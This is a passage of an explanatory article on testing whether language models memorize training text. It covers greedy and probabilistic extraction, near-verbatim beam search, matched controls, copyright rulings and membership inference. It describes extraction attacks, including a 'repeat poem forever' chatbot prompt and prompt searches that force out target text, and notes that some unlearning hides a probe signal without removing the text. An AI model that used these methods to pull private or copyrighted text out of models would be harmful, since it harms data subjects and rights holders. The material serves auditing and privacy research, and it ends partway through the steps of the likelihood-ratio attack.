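# Memorization tests as lower bounds: why failing to detect stored content does not show that a model has forgotten it

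## What a memorization test can and cannot show

A memorization test checks whether a language model still stores a particular text from its training data. Researchers use these tests to gauge privacy risk, developers publish the results when they release models, and parties to copyright suits cite them in court. Testers usually give the model the opening of a text and check whether it continues word for word. If it does, and the passage is too long and specific to be a lucky guess, the model must store the text in some form. A failure can mean that the model doesn't store the text, or only that the tester used the wrong prompt.

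### Weights, tokens and probabilities

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts as the model processes a large body of text, the *training data*. The trained model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". The weights contain no separate file for each training text, and even the people who build a model can rarely identify the numbers that hold a given passage. Most research on stored text therefore studies what the model does when someone prompts it.

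A *decoding* procedure turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step, so the same prompt gives the same output each time, barring hardware variation. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so "Harry" may be followed by "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next, even though the probabilities are identical.

The *generation probability* of a passage is the chance that the model produces exactly that passage after a given prompt. One finds it by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens, each conditioned on everything before it:

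P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The probability that a model generates a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that if each token has a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole passage is about 0.5% for fifty tokens and about 0.0027% for a hundred. A probability of one in a thousand is therefore already remarkable for a fifty-token passage, since the model must give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

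### Stored text and reproduced text

*Memorization* means that a model's weights encode information about a specific training text, which leads the model to give that text unusually high probability under some query. *Extraction* means getting the model to reproduce memorized text in its output. Extraction requires memorization, but plenty of memorized text never comes out. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for *The Da Vinci Code* in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The model gave passages covering 68.5% of the novel higher generation probabilities than it gave any passage from a later Dan Brown book, published after the model's training ended. Passages covering only 12.3% of the novel would almost certainly come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

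*Retention* is the continued storage of content in the weights, whether or not any test currently brings it out. An attempt to get rid of content may result in *removal*, which takes the information out of the weights, or *suppression*, which leaves it there but makes it harder to bring out. A filter on a commercial chatbot is a clear example of suppression, because it blocks a passage before it reaches the user and leaves the model unchanged. Methods that edit the weights are harder to classify. These include most methods of *unlearning*, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had not learned certain content.

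The method in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trains a small classifier to detect, from a model's internal activations, whether the model has memorized a passage, and then alters the model so that the classifier stops working. In Mistral-7B, this reduced recall of the memorized texts, and the classifier's accuracy at the five targeted layers fell from 0.988–1.000 to 0.500–0.714. At an untargeted layer, accuracy was still 0.881. An auditor who read only the five targeted layers could reasonably have reported that the memorized signal was mostly gone.

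Such a classifier is one kind of *probe*. In the broad sense, a probe is any fixed procedure for detecting retention, made up of a query, a way of reading the response and a rule for deciding whether the content was retained. One example is prompting the model with the first fifty tokens of a page, decoding greedily and requiring an exact match. Changing any of these choices makes a different probe, which may produce a different result for the same model and page.

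### Why a hit proves more than a miss

Let x be a text and q a query, and let S(x, q) measure how far the model's response to q favours x beyond what one would expect from a model that had never seen it. Let Q be the set of all possible queries. Retention is then an existence claim:

the model retains x if S(x, q) > t for at least one q in Q,

where t is a threshold high enough to rule out coincidence. A tester can try only some finite set T of those queries, and the best result within a part can equal the best result in the whole but never exceed it:

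max S(x, q) over T ≤ max S(x, q) over Q

A single successful query in T shows that the content can be retrieved, but if every query in T fails, a query outside T might still retrieve it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible fifty-token prompts, and a tester could also vary the decoding rule or examine the network's internals.

The argument holds only if hits are genuine. If any query could count, every text would pass, because a tester can paste a passage into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) points out that people can coerce a language model into outputting almost any string, and that a model can answer a sum it has never seen. An output that matches the training data therefore doesn't show memorization by itself. To account for this, testers run the same procedure on matched controls, which are similar texts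 from outside the training data, and count a score as a hit only if no control reaches it.

Cooper and colleagues designed their test to produce either a claim that the model has memorized the text or no claim, so it never produces a result of "not memorized". The calibration limits how often the test wrongly flags unseen text, but they state that it gives no information about how much memorized text the test misses.

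Lemley and Cooper describe prompting Llama 3.1 70B with a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and getting back a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, which shows that the weights hold the book. They ran the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was in Llama's training data according to a court record, using opening prompts of several lengths. The model produced plausible noir narration but nothing close to Kadrey's text. The output did include the hero's name, James Stark, and the nickname Sandman Slim, neither of which was in the prompt. Those names may come from reviews rather than the novel, so they prove little about the novel's text. But they do show that a verbatim test can fail on a book even when the weights hold some information about it. Lemley and Cooper write only that the model "apparently" did not retain enough to reproduce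 the book, and they think later methods will probably extract more than current ones can.

### What a miss is worth

None of this makes a negative result worthless. A miss shifts the odds, and the size of the shift depends on the probe's *sensitivity*, the share of retained items that it detects. Write π for the probability of retention before the test, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate, the share of never-seen items that the probe wrongly reports as memorized. Bayes' rule gives

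P(retained | miss) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose the odds are even beforehand (π = 0.5) and the probe never raises a false alarm (f = 0). If it detects 20% of retained items, a miss leaves a probability of 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%, that the model retains the text. The test has moved the tester from 50% to 44%. If the probe detects 95% of retained items, the same miss leaves 0.025 / 0.525, or 4.8%. The starting point matters as well:

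| Probability of retention before the test | After a miss, 20% sensitivity | After a miss, 50% sensitivity | After a miss, 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 31% |

Duplication in the training data makes memorization more likely, so for a famous text that appears there hundreds of times, a tester might reasonably start with a probability near 90% that the model has memorized it (bottom row). Even if a probe with 95% sensitivity then finds nothing, the probability is still almost one in three.

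Repeating a weak probe helps less when the probes are similar, because similar probes tend to fail on the same texts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has stored a passage, and each probe detects stored passages 20% of the time. Ten misses from independent probes would lower that chance to about 10%. But if all ten probes use the opening of the passage as a prompt, and the model associates the passage with something else, the chance stays close to 44%, which is where a single miss would put it.

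### Why sensitivity is usually unknown

To measure a probe's sensitivity, we need to count how many texts it finds from a set that the model is known to retain. A list of training texts can't serve as this set because models don't retain everything they train on. If the probe misses a training text, the model may never have stored it.

A tester can confirm that a model retains a text only by detecting it with some probe, so estimates of a probe's sensitivity are biased upward. Suppose probe A finds 40 texts, and probes A and B together find 100. Measured against those 100, A's sensitivity is 40%. If the model also retains another 100 texts that neither probe detects, A's true sensitivity is 20%. A lower bound on what the model retains therefore gives only an upper bound on the probe's sensitivity, and a tester who uses that upper bound in Bayes' rule will be too confident that a missed text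 is absent.

Auditors can get around part of this problem by inserting *canaries*, made-up strings such as fake passwords, into the training data and trying to recover them afterwards. They then know which of these texts the model saw, but still not which it kept, and a probe that works well on canaries may work badly on ordinary prose. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of canaries in fine-tuning, notes, drawing on earlier audits, that measured leakage depends heavily on the audit's design. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that facts a model has encoded are easier to recall when the query resembles the conditions of training. A probe's sensitivity therefore varies with the kind of content and the way that content appeared in training.

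Testers also give up sensitivity deliberately. Cooper and colleagues observe that the field treats falsely claiming memorization as worse than missing it, and sets its thresholds accordingly. This makes sense for proving memorization, but it makes the tests poorly suited to proving its absence.

### What the bound is a bound on

People who call a memorization result a lower bound can mean quite different quantities.

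The most common lower bound is on the number of stored items. A tester runs a probe over a sample of training texts and reports the share it flags. Cooper and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from that share and treat the difference as a lower bound on all the memorization latent in the model, assuming that their controls match. Lemley and Cooper mention published estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Each estimate is specific to a model, dataset and procedure, and another procedure might find more.

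A test result can also give a lower bound on how much information a model stores about one item. *How much do language models memorize?* defines memorization as the amount of information a model retains about a specific text beyond its general knowledge of such texts. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar measure, *exposure*, which compares how strongly a model has memorized a sequence with random chance. For example, if a passage would have a probability of 10⁻²¹ based on general predictability alone, but the model gives it 10⁻³, the difference is eighteen orders of magnitude, or about 60 bits. This figure is a lower bound because a better prompt might reveal a larger difference.

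An exact-match test discards most of this information because it scores a continuation with one wrong word the same as gibberish. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes tests for *approximate memorization* that recover some of it. These tests count the edits needed to turn the output into the original and accept any output that needs fewer than a set number.

Disclosure risk, the chance that someone gets the text out, is the hardest of these quantities to pin down. If a passage has generation probability p under a given prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10⁻³, a few thousand attempts will almost certainly produce it. Cooper and colleagues calculate that at p = 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Yet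 in one of the books they tested, a probability above 10⁻²⁷ was enough to support a claim of memorization. A test can therefore show that the weights hold a passage even when no one could realistically expect to sample it.

The risk that an extraction test measures is a lower bound on what a determined attacker can achieve, because the attacker may know a better prompt or decoding method. Some search-based decoding methods, for example, recover low-probability passages with about as much compute as generating twenty samples. The result is not a lower bound for ordinary users, and may well overstate their risk, because they do not prompt the model with the first fifty tokens of a novel.

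### The objection that unreachable text does not matter

If nobody can get a text out of a model, whether the model still stores it makes little difference to everyday leakage. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) notes that success in targeted extraction does not predict what a model produces in standard use. Lemley and Cooper add that someone who needs a thousand attempts to get a book out of a model will probably find the book elsewhere. A company that wants to know whether its customer-service bot will repeat training text should measure what the bot produces in ordinary conversations, and does not need to find out what else the model stores.

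The claim that "nobody can" recover stored content covers every method, including those not yet invented, but the evidence for it is a set of failed attempts. While a company keeps the model on its own servers, it can limit who queries it, how often and through which filters, and it can respond when a new method appears. Once the company publishes the weights, it loses these controls, and anyone with a copy can remove the filters, choose the decoding rule, read the activations, and try again years later with better tools.

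Further training can also make stored content extractable. A developer may adapt a model to a new task by *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on additional data. Lemley and Cooper cite work in which fine-tuning on some books made it possible to extract other books that the model had seen only in its original training. A test run before fine-tuning, even if accurate for the original model, would have been a poor guide to what the fine-tuned model could output.

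Some legal claims directly concern what the weights contain. In July 2026 the German collecting society GEMA won most of its case against Suno, the company behind an AI music generator. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) orders Suno, among other things, to stop reproducing the songs in Germany by storing parameters in its model. That part of the order is separate from the parts about what users hear. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court held that it is enough for the parameters to fix the work in a form that technical means can make perceptible. This standard is much like the existence claim above, since it can be met even if ordinary users have not found a means that works. The court had positive evidence. GEMA had entered lyrics, titles and musical styles, up to 176 times for one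 song, and the court inferred from the length and complexity of the matches that they were not due to chance.

The judgment is not final, and an earlier ruling for GEMA against OpenAI was under appeal in August 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026). The High Court in London took the opposite view of an image generator in November 2025, holding in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

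American courts have not yet decided whether a model is itself a copy of what it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper expect them to ask how easy the work is to extract, and think a court might dismiss as trivial a copy that no one can practically reach, which would give the practical objection some legal force. But if a court does find a copy in the weights, they argue, it can infringe even if the model never outputs any of it, and every download of an openly released model makes another copy. They also expect the answer for a given book to change as extraction methods improve, so a defendant who relies on a failed extraction today may later face a successful one from the same weights.

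## Output-matching tests on known training text

The standard way to test whether a model continues a training text word for word is called *discoverable extraction*. It typically has four steps:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. Split it into a *prefix* of 50 tokens and a *suffix* of 50 tokens, which is about 37 words.
3. Give the model the prefix and generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding.
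4. Count the passage as extracted if the output matches the suffix exactly.

The lengths of the prefix and continuation vary between studies. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) mentions one study with prefixes of up to 500 tokens and another that used 32 tokens each for the prefix and the continuation. The test takes little compute because it needs only one run per passage, and anyone who repeats it should get the same answer. But the tester tries only one prompt, checks one continuation, accepts only a perfect match, and fixes in advance how much text must match. A model can retain a passage and still fail because of any of these choices.

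### One prompt and one continuation

The discoverable extraction rate is a lower bound on memorization too, because other prompts may elicit more of the training text than the true prefix does. Training adjusted the model's weights to predict this suffix after this prefix, so it was natural to assume that no other prompt could do better and that the rate was an upper bound. That assumption fails most plainly for chatbots, which tend to reply to a text rather than continue it, as Cooper and colleagues point out in their study of books. Attackers have extracted training text from chatbots with prompts unrelated to that text. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, also by Cooper and colleagues, cites one such attack, a request to repeat the word "poem" forever. Even a model that does continue its prompt may produce more of the training text when the surrounding context is different.

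Greedy decoding loses text in a way that is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a model gives 49 of the 50 tokens in a suffix a probability of 0.99 each. It gives the remaining token 0.4, because at that point a rival word has a probability of 0.45. Greedy decoding picks the rival every time, so the test fails on the first run and on every later one. Yet the probability of the whole suffix is

0.99⁴⁹ × 0.4 ≈ 0.61 × 0.4 ≈ 0.24

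Someone sampling from the model would get the exact text about one time in four and have a 95% chance of seeing it within 11 attempts.

Hayes and colleagues found a training passage that Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data, can reproduce by sampling but not by greedy decoding. Given the start of the passage, the model's top choice was correct for the first 36 tokens of the suffix, the text that follows. The correct 37th token was its second choice, so greedy decoding picked a different token and produced a different text from there. Given the correct 37th token, the model's top choice would have been correct at every remaining position. With sampling restricted to the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the true suffix, higher than its chance of producing the greedy output. A user would need about six attempts on average to see the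 true suffix.

This can happen because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each position, which does not always produce the most likely passage. Some earlier researchers defended greedy decoding by arguing that random sampling favours novel wording and so makes matches rarer. That argument is reasonable for a single attempt, but it doesn't hold for a user who can try again.

### Probability instead of yes or no

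The remedy that Hayes and colleagues propose is *probabilistic extraction*. The tester works out the generation probability p of the true suffix and asks how many attempts it would take to see it. The chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, reaches a chosen level of confidence c when

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

To find p, the tester runs the whole passage through the model once and reads off the probabilities of the true tokens, without generating any text. This is called *teacher forcing*, and it takes no more computation than the greedy test. As a check, Hayes and colleagues sampled 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies agreed with the formula.

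On 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which are in Pythia's training data, the greedy test extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. Under top-40 sampling with unlimited attempts, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. The greedy test can also rank models incorrectly. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but GPT-Neo had the higher probabilistic extraction rate at every number of attempts tested.

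The figures of 9.04% and 16.07% are upper limits on what top-40 sampling can produce, and the models may have memorized more. If even one token of a suffix is not among the model's 40 most likely tokens at its position, top-40 sampling gives the whole suffix a probability of zero. A passage with 49 near-certain tokens and one very unexpected one, perhaps a misspelt name, would look the same as a passage the model had never seen.

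The greedy test also overstates how much memorized text a casual user would see. A passage can pass the test with a fairly low overall probability, as long as each correct token is slightly more likely than any alternative. For Pythia 2.8B, if a passage counts as extracted only when it is 99.9% certain to appear at least once, a user needs more than 169 attempts per passage to match the greedy extraction rate.

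A model allowed this many attempts might produce the right text by chance. To test for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same procedure on 10,000 emails from a spam-filtering dataset as a stand-in for unseen text. For passages with at least a 10% chance of appearing, the rate on these emails was practically zero up to 50,000 attempts. At very large numbers of attempts, it was still below 1%, compared with more than 5% for the Enron emails. Chance therefore explains little of the difference between greedy and probabilistic rates, though spam and office email are not especially similar.

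### Nearly exact copies

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how much text an exact-match rule misses. The paper counts a continuation as near-verbatim if at most five single-token insertions, deletions or replacements turn it into the true suffix. A passage's near-verbatim probability is the sum of the probabilities of all such continuations.

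Adding up the probabilities of all near-matching suffixes directly is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than 10¹² variants that differ from it in at most two positions, even without counting insertions or deletions. Sampling is possible but slow, because reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes around 100,000 outputs per passage.

The method adapts *beam search*, a decoding procedure that follows several continuations at once. Starting from the prefix, it keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and extends each by the model's 40 most likely next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates for the next step. At the last step it keeps all the candidates, and the tester adds up the exact probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix. This total is a lower bound on the probability that the model generates a near-verbatim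 suffix, because the search may have dropped some near-verbatim continuations at earlier steps. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

The search works because memorized passages stay close to the model's top choices. Any token that is not the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, so ten such tokens would bring a continuation's probability below 0.1%. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can therefore depart from the first choice at no more than nine positions, which makes it likely to survive the pruning. The search is much less reliable for passages with very low probabilities.

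In one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B gave the exact suffix a probability of 14.3%, but greedy decoding produced a slightly different version and so failed the standard test. A beam search found near-verbatim continuations with a combined probability of at least 71.6%, so the model would usually reproduce the passage with a few small changes.

On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, Cooper and colleagues used the same prefixes throughout and changed only the decoding and matching rules:

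| Share of passages extracted | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Generation probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The tests flagged almost none of the 5,000 passages written after the model's training, so nearly all of these hits should be genuine. The standard test, in the top left cell, found fewer than a quarter as many passages as the most permissive one. Its sensitivity on this material is therefore at most about 24%, so a miss barely changes the odds that the model has memorized a passage.

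The gap between exact and near-verbatim matching was wider for larger models. In *The Great Gatsby*, near-verbatim matching found 76 passages that exact matching had missed in Llama 2 7B, and 1,606 in Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of the passages in the 70B model, the exact-match probability was zero under top-40 sampling, so no number of attempts would have produced them word for word. One passage had a near-verbatim probability of 86.3% even though its exact probability was below the cutoff. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the training data may have included several editions of the novel, in which case the model could have learned the text well without consistently reproducing one edition's punctuation.

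### Partly stored texts

If a model has stored little from a page except one 30-token sentence, a test that always requires 50 correct tokens will miss that sentence. Where the text is split into prefix and suffix also matters, because a memorized passage may begin in the middle of the suffix, where the prefix doesn't help the model reach it.

For whole books, Cooper and colleagues deal with the second problem by moving the test through the text ten characters at a time. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so it yields about 27,000 overlapping passages, and nearly every character falls within many suffixes. For each character, they record the highest probability among the suffixes that contain it. This shows where in the book extraction succeeds, whereas a random sample of passages gives only an average.

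They applied the sliding window to 200 books and 14 open models. With a cutoff of 0.1%, most models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984* and the Harry Potter novel described earlier. Averaging over many books would have hidden these cases, as would testing a few passages from each book if those passages happened not to be memorized. The sliding window can find memorized passages that other tests would miss because of their position, but it misses short ones because every window requires 50 correct tokens.

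Testers could find shorter memorized passages by shortening the suffix, but models can often complete short phrases they have never seen. The shortest usable suffix and the lowest probability that should count as evidence of memorization depend on how well the model predicts unseen text of the same kind.

### Matched controls

Cooper and colleagues set out to measure this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They draw their matched controls from the same kind of source as the training passages, in the same format and of the same length, and use the generation probability as the score. For a passage s and N controls, they define the *conformal p-value* as

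p̂(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

A small p̂(s) means that hardly any unseen text scores as high as s. The tester chooses a false-positive rate α before looking at any scores, and claims memorization whenever p̂(s) ≤ α.

Equivalently, a passage counts as memorized if it scores strictly higher than the Kth-highest control, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down to a whole number. With 5,000 controls and α = 0.1%, K is 5, so a passage must score above the fifth-highest control.

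The guarantee holds because, if the model had never seen s and the tester had picked s in the same way as the controls, the score of s would be equally likely to land in any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it lands in the top K is then K/(N + 1), which is at most α, and ties can only make it smaller. This is true for any distribution of scores. The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 5,000 controls, the lowest false-positive rate the tester can guarantee is 1 in 5,001.

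Let G be the share of training passages above the threshold. The lower bound described earlier, with K/(N + 1) as the certified false-positive rate, is then

calibrated memorization rate = G − K/(N + 1)

Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They drew 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Their first experiment used greedy decoding and exact matching. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive floor set by the controls was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, against a floor of 0.04%. That floor came from a single control, which contained older text from the training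 data.

Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, so it has no threshold to adjust. Scoring the same passages by generation probability under top-40 sampling, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, required a probability of at least 0.95 for a 10-token suffix but only 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ for a 50-token suffix. At these thresholds, 1.06% of the short suffixes and 2.64% of the long ones counted as memorized. The short suffixes therefore supported fewer claims of memorization, although they had looked like the better test because the model reproduced far more of them.

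Controls therefore help detect memorization as well as guard against false alarms. The earlier studies used a cautious cutoff of 0.1%. For long Wikipedia passages, the controls justified a cutoff more than 100 times lower, so a generation probability of 10⁻⁴, which the old cutoff would have rejected, became good evidence of memorization.

The guarantee depends on the controls. If the control set contains text that the model has seen, the threshold rises and the test misses more memorized text. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000 controls. At the strictest setting, removing them raised the calibrated memorization rate for the same model about sevenfold, from 0.44% to 3.06%. If the controls are instead harder to predict than the training passages, the threshold is too low and the test counts ordinary prediction as memorization. Some texts have no close match. For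 example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so a tester has to compare the old ones with other mysteries and report the mismatch.

The certified rate is also an average over all the sets of controls that a tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true false-positive rate exceeds the certified rate in 44% of draws but stays below 0.18% in 95% of them. Anyone relying on a single set of controls should quote the 0.18% bound.

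### Whole books against their authors' later work

A copyright dispute usually concerns one book, so a false-positive rate measured across many passages doesn't directly apply. Cooper and colleagues therefore paired four books from Books3, a collection of pirated books in Llama's training data, with later books by the same authors that appeared after Llama 3.1's training data ended. They scored every overlapping passage in each book and set the threshold at the highest score in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten. Before setting the threshold, they removed quotations from older works, because a single famous line could have pushed it close to 1. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

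For Llama 3.1 70B, the results were:

| Book | Threshold | Share of book above it | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | not reported |

The last column shows that most of the evidence is strong. Passages covering more than half of *The Da Vinci Code* score at least five orders of magnitude higher than anything in Dan Brown's later novel.

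Much less of the text would come out in practice, as the earlier figures for *The Da Vinci Code* showed. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, allowing up to five edits raises the extractable share from 12.3% to 18.7%. At the memorization threshold, however, the share is 68.5% for exact text and 51.5% for near-verbatim text, even though every exact copy is also a near-verbatim one. This happens because teacher forcing gives the exact probability of the true suffix, however small, while the beam search for near-verbatim text drops continuations with very low probabilities. A test that accepts more kinds of match can therefore find less if its search is weaker.

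The 12.3% figure also applies only to random sampling. The beam search recovered exact passages, covering 1.8% of the novel, that 100,000 random attempts would probably not have produced.

Only one passage of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, scored above the threshold, although the book is in Books3. Its scores as a whole were indistinguishable from those of Finder's 2025 novel *The Oligarch's Daughter*. This is stronger evidence against storage than a failed greedy test. The same procedure found large amounts of text from three other books, so it works on this model, and a weak memory of the whole novel should have raised its scores even if no passage reached the threshold. Extensive verbatim storage of *Killer Instinct* is therefore unlikely. But Cooper and colleagues used only the book's own text as prompts and looked only for its exact wording. Llama could still store short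 phrases from the book, its plot, or passages that need a different prompt, so the result does not show that the book is absent.

### The dispute over false positives

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) argues that extraction tests overcount memorization because many supposed hits are merely common text. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name, whether or not it remembers the sentence. The paper's metric compares the probability of a suffix after its true prefix with its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. A passage counts as memorized only if the first probability is high and much larger than the second. On the largest OPT and Llama models tested, the metric excluded between 55% and 90% of the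 passages that a simple probability test would call memorized. It excluded about 40% in a benchmark of passages that each appear only once in the training data.

Tiwari and colleagues checked the metric against a more compute-intensive standard, in which they retrained a model without the passage and measured how much worse it did. The correlation was 0.71 across 50 Wikipedia passages in small GPT-2 models. The suffixes were all names, such as "United States of America", and for each retraining they removed only the one pairing of prefix and suffix, leaving the name wherever else it appeared. That is a sensible way to test whether the model remembers a particular pairing, which is what they set out to measure.

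The prior-aware test addresses a narrower question than whether the weights hold the text. For example, a model that has stored a licence notice found word for word in thousands of training documents may produce it after many different prefixes. The notice would then fail the test as "common" because the model has stored it so well. Some of the passages behind the 55–90% figure are surely ordinary phrases that any good model would predict, but others may be stored text that the model can produce in many contexts. The figure is therefore not the share of extraction results that are wrong about storage. Tiwari and colleagues also state that the metric places no limit on what an attacker could extract.

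A related criticism, made in *How much do language models memorize?* and other works, is that models sometimes complete text verbatim that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that the studies behind this criticism did not remove near-duplicates, so a model may have been trained on almost the same passage from another source, which is likely for something as famous as the US Constitution. They add that the criticism would fail even if the text were truly unseen, because a procedure that often reproduces unseen text will also do so for the controls, and the threshold will rise to match. This second reply is stronger because it does not depend on how many of the disputed completions were near-duplicates.

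The criticism applies more strongly to powerful attacks. One published method searches for a prompt, often a string of nonsense, that makes the model produce a target text, and counts the text as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the target. Cooper and colleagues tried it on Llama 2 13B, after loosening the success rule because the original code often accepted prompts that did not produce the target. A 14-token prompt produced the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line about missing all the shots you don't take. A 22-token prompt produced a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training. Two quotations are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that passing this test does not prove memorization. In the extreme case, the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. The chat version of OLMo 2 32B did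 so for 70.1% of 3,000 training passages and 70.6% of 3,000 unseen ones.

With matched controls, strengthening any of these attacks doesn't produce more false claims of memorization, as long as the controls go through the identical procedure. Whatever raises the scores of unseen text also raises the threshold. A stronger attack may not reveal more memorization either, because it finds new stored text only if it raises that text's scores more than the controls' scores. If a prompt search can force almost any sentence out of the model, the controls score as high as the memorized passages, so the test fails to detect the memorization.

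Calibration still does not show how often the test misses memorized text. The misses are most obvious for short text. In the Wikipedia experiment, a ten-token phrase counted only if its probability was at least 0.95, so the test would have missed a memorized phrase that the model completed correctly half the time.

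## Loss and membership tests

Extraction tests check whether a model can continue a text from a given point. A simpler test measures how well the model predicts the text as a whole. The tester runs the text through the model and computes its *loss*, the average negative log-probability per token:

L(x) = −(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in *nats*. At a loss of 3 nats, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 5% (as a geometric mean). Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a surprisingly low loss on a text suggests that the model was trained on it, but an ordinary loss is much harder to interpret.

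### A memorized number in an ordinary letter

Suppose a 200-token letter contains a ten-digit account number, with one token per digit, and the other 190 tokens have an average loss of 3 nats. A model that has never seen the number gives each correct digit a probability of 0.1, while a model that has memorized it gives each one 0.9.

| | Number never seen | Number memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the ten digits | 2.30 | 0.11 |
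| Loss on the whole letter | 2.97 | 2.86 |
| Probability of producing the number after the text before it | 1 in 10 billion | 35% |

Anyone who prompts the model with the start of the letter has about a one in three chance of getting the account number. Yet the letter's average loss per token has fallen by only 0.11 nats, far less than the variation between letters. In a letter of 1,000 tokens, the drop would be 0.02 nats.

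Loss also depends on how predictable a text is. A page of part numbers might have a loss of 6 before training and 5 afterwards, while a cover letter full of stock phrases might have a loss of 2 in a model that has never seen it. A tester who uses a single threshold of, say, 3 for all texts will flag the cover letter as training data and miss the part numbers.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect in an image classifier. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which a loss test would flag most strongly as training data, only 48% were training images. The classifier had not trained on any of the 1% with the highest loss, so a high loss was excellent evidence that an image was not in the training data. But the classifier had trained until it labelled every training image correctly, so there was almost no chance of a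 high loss on any of them. Language models train on most of their texts only once or a few times and fit few of them so closely.

### Comparing a model with models that never saw the text

*Membership inference* means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. If these decisions are right more often than chance, and the members and non-members do not otherwise differ, the weights must hold some information about the items. The better methods correct for how hard each item is to predict by training *reference models*, some with the item and some without it, to see what loss to expect in each case.

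The best known is the *likelihood-ratio attack*, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced. To test a text x, the tester takes these steps:

1. Draw many training sets at random from a large pool of texts, so that about half of the sets contain x.
2. Train a reference model on each set, with the same architecture and training recipe as the target model.
3. Compute every reference model's loss on x. The models trained with x give an "in" distribution of losses, and those trained without it give an "out" distribution.
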